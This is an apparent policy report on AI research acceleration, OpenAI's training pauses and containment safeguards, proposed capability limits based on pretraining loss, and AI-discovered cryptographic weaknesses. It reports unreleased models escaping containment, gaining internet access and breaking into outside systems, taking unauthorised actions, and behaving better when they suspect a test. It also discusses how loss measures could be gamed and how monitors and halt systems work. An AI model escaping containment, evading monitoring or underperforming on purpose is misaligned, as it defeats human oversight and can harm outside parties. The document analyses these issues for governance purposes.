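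Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but their agreement depends heavily on the assumption that labour counts for half of the result. If it counted for a third, the same tripling would take 27 times the labour, and if it counted for two-thirds, about five times.

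Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible.

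An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether a company is above or below two. An official who writes such a threshold into a rule should say in advance what happens when the interval includes it. Waiting until the whole interval lies above two would mean acting late, perhaps by several models. Who does the measuring also matters. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

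Other companies set their thresholds differently. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that Google lists both of its AI research thresholds as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch gives roughly a 30% chance that this will change by late 2027.

### A forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for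 the superhuman researcher, and he gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029.

METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. The forecasters also extended several recent trends:

| What the forecasters extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent pace of improvement in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
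| The extra research speed gained with each point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall close together, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company and some of it from the same staff estimates. If Anthropic's index overstates the acceleration, several of the dates move later.

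The central figure is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. At 1.4, with the same 80% share, which METR called a guess, AI would have raised the pace to only about 1.3 times the old one. The index mostly measures tasks with clear answers, which agents do best, while the forecast requires AI to surpass people at choosing and inventing, where agents did badly in Epoch's test and in the two rejected papers. Anyone who names a date is assuming that those skills will improve on schedule.

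The forecasters' own record is a reason for caution in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows that they had hardly changed their dates by August. Their most aggressive forecast at that point gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. A model that gave this result such a low probability may have been badly wrong about how AI research works, and adjusting it to fit one new figure doesn't prove that it is right now.

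None of this shows that the forecast is too early. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and the agents that failed Epoch's test and wrote the rejected papers are weaker than the models Anthropic was using internally by October. But outsiders can't examine the best evidence on either side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it allowed more than one interpretation. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is likely enough that officials should prepare for it, but the forecast is too uncertain for them to plan only for that case.

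### What officials could watch

The speed of research inside companies is the most direct measure, but it is hard to judge from public models. IFP noted that Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August, before the autumn's releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the data on its internal models rule this out. Officials would therefore need regular scores for unreleased models, and the tests would have to keep getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

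The share of research that AI does is hard to measure. The volume of code is a poor guide, because AI makes code so easy to produce that much of it is code nobody would have bothered to write before. Staff surveys have the faults METR found in Anthropic's. Companies' own summaries depend on how they define their terms. The Decoder reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research. This may not mean the research is almost fully automated, because if small course corrections during experiments count as directional decisions, people may still be making nearly all the important ones. Officials could at least use Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks to put the same questions to every company. For each task, they could ask who chooses the work, who does it, and how often a person checks it.

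Computing power is harder to misreport than opinion, because chips and electricity leave records. The useful figure is how a company divides it between training, experiments and serving customers. IFP also suggests comparing how much goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. A steep rise in the AI share would suggest that the company had begun to trust its models' judgement, whatever it said in public. Computing data can also help rule out explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which left better methods and AI assistance as more likely causes.

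Chan and colleagues would combine such figures with measures of oversight. They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. If agents produce five times as many experiments and the same people review them, the gap is likely to grow even if every agent behaves well. Their measures include how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how many defects people later find in AI-produced work, which are especially informative together. A rise in high-stakes use alone might reflect better models, but if defects also rose, that would suggest the company was handing over decisions faster than it could check them.

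### How much companies should have to show

IFP's report answers a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. It makes 23 recommendations, and those on visibility are among the most useful. Companies would publish how they divide their computing power, what they delegate to AI, how often people review the work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, place staff inside companies, and draw up thresholds for automated research with responses agreed in advance.

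The weak point in IFP's proposal is its reliance on companies to publish most of this voluntarily. It recommends legal mandates only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that specify how models should behave. IFP considers commercial worries about the rest manageable because the leading companies already know most of one another's methods. Anthropic's conduct suggests otherwise. It gave METR access that no law required but still redacted the evidence because it "could accelerate other AI developers", and a less cooperative company would publish less.

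Chan and colleagues suggest a better way to handle the sensitive figures. Companies would report them confidentially to governments, and perhaps the public would see industry-wide totals. A total would show whether AI research overall was speeding up without revealing how any one company did it. It could also hide a single company pulling ahead, so officials would still need each company's figures. Governments would have to guard those figures well, because a rival would want to steal a record of which methods work.

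The staffing looks feasible. If a team of METR's size can assess one company, about a dozen people could keep five under continuous review. That is a large part of CAISI's present staff of about 30 but a small part of the 184 that IFP proposes. Access would be harder to get than staff, because a company can control what a team learns if the team has to ask permission for each document.

Existing law does little to help. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had escaped and broken into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closest to addressing AI that accelerates AI research. It covers an internal model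 that "when unprompted" shows it can do so materially. Read literally, that excludes the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, because researchers there prompt the models.

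## OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits on capability

A developer can slow AI research down when it moves faster than anyone can assess the results. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026 because it wasn't sure it could contain its models. In November it proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to their systems' capabilities.

### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the suspension to the July break-out, which the company calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

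The Critical level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the lower level, High, OpenAI may not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The two-week pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them to find weak points, and monitor more of the training. Some work stopped for longer. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and many jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. In July, OpenAI had also stopped staff from using a new model that had taken unauthorised actions.

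The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from an environment meant to prevent it, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company's kill switch had failed.

A model escaped about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements. The escape might have been worse without the August work, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell. But two weeks had clearly not been enough to fix containment. The hold on the largest run was better designed because OpenAI would not lift it until smaller runs had produced evidence that the model behaved well and the safeguards worked. A pause with a fixed end date can end before anyone has that evidence.

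Pausing alone also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI later said the September pause had "a real competitive cost", and no rival had to stop with it. At least one competitor evidently kept going, since 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, describes unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November.

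### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the new safeguards by stage, covering research, use by staff, and release. A model must now pass a review before moving to the next stage. This corrects a weakness in the older practice of concentrating on release, since the July and September escapes both happened before release.

OpenAI no longer gives its frontier models live internet access during research, a change that Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The change is meant to protect outsiders at the stage when OpenAI knows least about a model's restraint. OpenAI explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The company also has its strongest models look for weaknesses in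 the containment. This is useful, but a search that finds no weaknesses is another negative test result, and it becomes less reassuring once OpenAI starts training a stronger model.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now halt a model's work. The system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the halt system itself fails, so that a model doesn't keep running unsupervised.

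The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they couldn't. In a slow case, an hour could pass before the halt, and the last 35 seconds would be about 1% of the delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the November document, notes that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI therefore no longer has to wait for staff in the case it has most reason to fear. Somebody probably still has to read the evidence when the misconduct is subtler.

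Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much as the model activity it covered. A company that does this has less computing power left for research than one that doesn't, which is a good argument for common rules.

### Safety cases

OpenAI also wants its staff to write a safety case before they continue a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. Unlike in an ordinary test, the developer has to show why the run is safe, and a lack of bad results isn't sufficient.

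To support a claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company, the staff could argue that the model lacks the skill to break out, that containment would hold if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is weak for an uneven system unless somebody has thoroughly tested the relevant skills, and OpenAI could hardly use it for Astra. For the second, the staff would have to explain why what happened in September won't happen again. For the third, they would have to account for models that behave better when they suspect a test. A good safety case would combine the last two arguments and state what would happen if either failed.

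OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, acknowledges that the company still has far to go. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. Engineers can calculate the load at which an aircraft's wing breaks, but no one can yet do the equivalent for a model still in training.

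Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the argument and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All three are part of OpenAI, which bears the financial cost of a delay.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

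Data the companies published around the same time support the point about stronger models. Anthropic's November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, and OpenAI's figures include an unreleased model that learned more from its initial training than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

Keeping such models inside the company has advantages. A few thousand employees are easier to vet and watch than hundreds of millions of customers. Criminals can't jailbreak a model that hasn't been released, and rivals can't collect its answers to train their own systems. If officials worry mainly about misuse or about Chinese developers catching up, internal use looks much safer than release.

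Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its own experience supports this. An unreleased early version of Claude Mythos Preview published details of an exploit, and another unreleased model was among those that broke into outsiders' accounts. The OpenAI model that escaped in September was also unreleased. A model inside the company may also have access to valuable code and may be used mainly to help build its successor.

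Officials would know less if a company kept its strongest model for internal use. They could spend months assessing a public model while the company worked with a much stronger one. There would also be no records of ordinary public use of the stronger model, and such records give the best evidence of restraint. Existing rules would only partly cover such a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

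Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. If either company keeps a model for internal use only, someone from outside will have to observe what the model does inside the company.

### Outside assessors

Both companies had just begun giving outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

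| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company may change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms are better for finding an ability that nobody expected, because an assessor with an employee's access can follow up a surprise. An assessor who has agreed to study a model's honesty may have no right to investigate if it turns out to be unusually good at biology. But OpenAI has admitted four organisations with different specialities, which together may notice things that METR would miss. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

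The redaction terms matter at least as much, because a company that can remove the reasons for a conclusion doesn't need a veto. "Confidential information" could cover nearly everything an outsider would want to know about an unreleased model. Anthropic's word "narrow" sounds stricter, but the public version of METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Most of that study was done before these terms came out.

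Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work permanently inside a bank, but METR has less power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and punish the bank, while METR is a non-profit that stays because Anthropic lets it. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be more like bank examiners. Still, METR now works inside both companies, and if it applies the same methods at each, officials may get their first comparable figures.

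### A proposal to limit capability

The pauses dealt with particular failures at one company. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed more general limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These evolving limits would restrict how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew.

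Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the worry that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if developers succeed in aligning it with human wishes. A person who can't follow a system's reasoning can't tell good advice from bad, so they can't really decide whether to take it. OpenAI therefore wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

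*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a limit that moves only when a developer has proved something is still a limit, but the criticism has merit if the developer also decides what counts as proof.

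### What perplexity measures

OpenAI did suggest a way to compare models. Eight days earlier, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) covered the idea under the headline *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. It reads the text in tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Over *N* tokens, the average loss is

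*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*,

and perplexity is e^*L*. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. It is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would forbid perplexity from falling below some value.

Pachocki bases his case on the idea that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that later training mainly harnesses them. A model that predicts text well has to learn whatever makes the text predictable, including grammar, facts and the logic of a program. Because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, he also describes pretraining as training a better compressor.

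overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's own loss figures, which companies normally guard. Average losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% and the mathematics model gave it 47%. OpenAI expects the further abilities at about 50%. These differences in probability are small, given how much the models differed in what they could do.

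*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years. At the new rate, it would take between five and six months, which would leave little time to agree on a limit at 0.69.

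The measure has some advantages over what officials have now. Loss can keep falling after a model has scored 100% on a hacking test, and it can be measured early, before a model has learned to act on anything. It is probably also better than a limit on computing power. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, often far fewer, so a threshold at that amount would have missed them.

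But the number is hard to interpret. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ", but no point on the scale marks where a model equals a person. That is a problem for a limit defined relative to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about what models past that score could do.

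### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) presents this as a verdict that OpenAI's speed limit won't work, which overstates Kaplan's position. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

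Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. The Chinese report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
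| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi (2026), observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that in OpenAI's own data, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. Yet GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, a capability that officials watching only the loss would have missed.

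Developers could also game the measure. Kaplan thinks they could easily adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Companies normally want to look good on a test, but here they would want to look worse, which resembles the sandbagging that testers already have to worry about.

Kaplan's last objection is that companies would still want better models, so a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count. He considers reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August, more likely to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a badly designed limit would hold back models' ability to predict and make their behaviour less restrained.

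Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are close to restraint and architectural insight, which can't be measured by how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had also spoken of limits based on loss and other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the headlines. A limit on loss alone would favour developers that are strong in reinforcement learning, so every company has a commercial stake in the choice of measure, but Kaplan's examples hold regardless.

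### Comparing companies

Even for pretraining alone, the two companies can't directly compare their figures, because OpenAI measured loss on held-out text from its own codebase, while Anthropic used its own data and units. Kaplan notes that one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Part of the trouble is that models divide text differently. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Suppose one model reads a phrase as two tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, while another reads it as one token and gives it a probability of one sixteenth. They predict the phrase equally well, since ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 16.

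Developers could make their losses comparable by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need to test on the same text, which none of them could train on. OpenAI is unlikely to give competitors its private code for such a test. A government institute could keep a secret collection of text and run the measurements itself, which would also make some kinds of gaming harder. Until then, a company could at most promise not to cross a point on its own loss curve.

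### One average or many limits

Another difficulty with uneven systems is that OpenAI's test text, a codebase, is mostly one kind of material. A model could improve enormously at biology without getting much better at predicting OpenAI's software. Broader test text would help, but an average score can hide exceptional ability in a few domains.

Two models could be tested on equal amounts of text about hacking and about everything else. One might have a loss of 2 on both halves, and the other a loss of 1 on hacking and 3 on the rest. Both would average 2, so both would have a perplexity of e² ≈ 7.4.

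| | Perplexity on hacking | Perplexity on the rest | Overall perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Second model | 2.7 | 20.1 | 7.4 |

The second model is far stronger in the domain that officials care about, but an overall limit treats the two alike. In a more realistic test, the difference would be even harder to detect. If hacking made up 1% of the text, a model could cut its hacking loss from 2 to 1 and lower its overall perplexity only from 7.39 to 7.32.

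Separate limits for each domain would catch this. A rule requiring extra safeguards when perplexity on hacking text fell below 5 would apply to the second model but not the first. It would also let a developer keep improving a model's translation or medical knowledge while its hacking skill was restricted. Researchers already measure loss separately on hundreds of kinds of text and code, so they can calculate perplexity for each domain.

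Limiting a model's loss in chosen domains has two serious problems. First, predicting text about a skill is different from having the skill, and reinforcement learning can widen the gap. For hacking, officials would do better to limit how many attacks the model can complete in a simulated network, measured after all training, and use the loss as an early warning. Second, somebody has to choose the domains, and a list drawn up in 2026 will no doubt omit the abilities that surprise people in 2027. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of an ability that its own policy didn't cover.

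Domains also overlap, which may be why Moonshot's filtering left most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill in place. A strict limit on hacking may therefore also limit programming, the ability companies earn most from. Companies would resist that much more strongly than, for example, a limit on knowledge of biological viruses.

Officials could use both measures, retesting when the overall loss falls by a set amount and acting when a model reaches the limit in a particular domain. A developer that had to repeat all its tests each time its loss fell by 0.02 would have done so about every eleven months at the old pace and would now do so about every seven weeks. This would at least give testers regular chances to find an ability that nobody had put on the list. The SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit capability growth, and officials would face the same choice of what to measure.

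### The Manchester Compact

Limits that developers set for themselves bind only those who agree, and OpenAI's proposal names nobody to check compliance. On the day the proposal appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Kaplan wants limits to prevent the same thing.

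In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China. It plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would supply some of what OpenAI left out, especially independent checks, and it could apply to Chinese developers that no American bill covers. It has no threshold yet, and no measure like OpenAI's, which has no one to apply it.

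Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. That order would delay a law. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and colleagues measured, a model with a loss of 0.76 at the start of 2027 will have a successor at about 0.60 by the end of the year, well past the window in which OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities.

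## The cryptography findings: restricting results instead of the model

Limits on the next model do not restrict discoveries already made with an existing one. This became a practical problem in cryptography in the autumn of 2026, when officials and AI companies tried to keep a few mathematical results secret.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages, payments and stored files. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent something, such as a software update, and whether anyone has altered it.

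Both depend on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633, but someone who starts with 8,633 has to search for the two factors. RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, relies on the same difficulty with numbers hundreds of digits long. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them because capable people have tried for decades to solve them and failed. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI skilled in mathematics might overturn the assumption that these problems are hard.

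A model with exceptional skill in cryptography is a security concern for a state even if every user is honest and the model does only what its users ask. A company's own researchers could find a weakness during a routine test, and the finding itself would then be dangerous. It may fit on a few pages, and anyone who steals them no longer needs the model. By then, it is too late to vet users, filter answers or cut the model off from the internet. No single company can fix the flaw the way Mozilla could fix Firefox, because it affects every product that uses the cryptographic method.

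### From HAWK to the NSA's request

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that an international team designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Such computers could break much of today's cryptography if anyone builds a large enough one. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review at NIST.

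Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a cryptographic attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A strength of *n* bits means an attacker needs about 2^*n* steps. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as promised, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no existing systems had to be replaced.

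The later findings that alarmed Washington are still secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

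On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

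The two companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). In it, they said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but the statement announced no pause.

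Later reports conflict over whether the NSA asked companies to pause this work. A Reuters story of 6 December, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at significant findings. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause on 8 December. The companies have publicly confirmed that they restricted the findings, but the evidence for a pause comes mostly from anonymous sources.

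### Who learns of a finding, and when

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It asked academics to confirm the result and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the attack and posted it to NIST's public mailing list. Security researchers disclose ordinary software flaws in roughly the same way, and it worked well here because the people who could fix HAWK were a small team with no customers.

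The undisclosed weaknesses affect cryptography that people already use, so the companies went to the government first. The circle then widened in stages.

| When | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | NSA and CAISI | The companies' progress, and later the weaknesses |
| By early December | Some technology companies, including Cloudflare | A private briefing |
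| 2 December | The public | That some cryptography in use is affected, but not which |
| Still waiting | Most academic cryptographers | The mathematics |

Millions of organisations have to fix their systems, and officials can't tell them all what the weaknesses are and still keep them secret. The government therefore told everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers, without explaining the weaknesses. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography.

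Even telling operators which methods to drop can give clues about the weakness. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cybersecurity specialist Soghoian (2026) describes how outsiders studied which methods the NSA wanted dropped and tried to infer where the weakness lay. A hostile intelligence service can do the same. Soghoian also complains that NIST has said very little and that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He fears that a rushed upgrade will take important systems down. A hospital that doesn't know which of its systems are most exposed can't sensibly decide which to replace first.

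Repair will take years in many places. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) notes that NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024 and that governments had set deadlines running to 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They can move quickly because they run most of those systems themselves. A utility with old controllers in hundreds of substations may have to send someone to each one.

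### An earlier bargain over cryptography papers

The NSA has asked researchers for restraint before. In the 1970s academics began publishing work on strong cryptography, which had until then been largely a government speciality. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that presenting such work at international meetings could break arms-export rules. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, wanted to patent, but lifted the order after protests.

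The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought talks with the universities. The American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. An author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee and would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

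Some researchers submitted papers, and the NSA seldom objected. But nobody had to take part, and cryptographers abroad had little reason to. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, but a reviewer had already passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The arrangement gradually faded as open research grew. In the 1990s the government instead tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, but that also failed.

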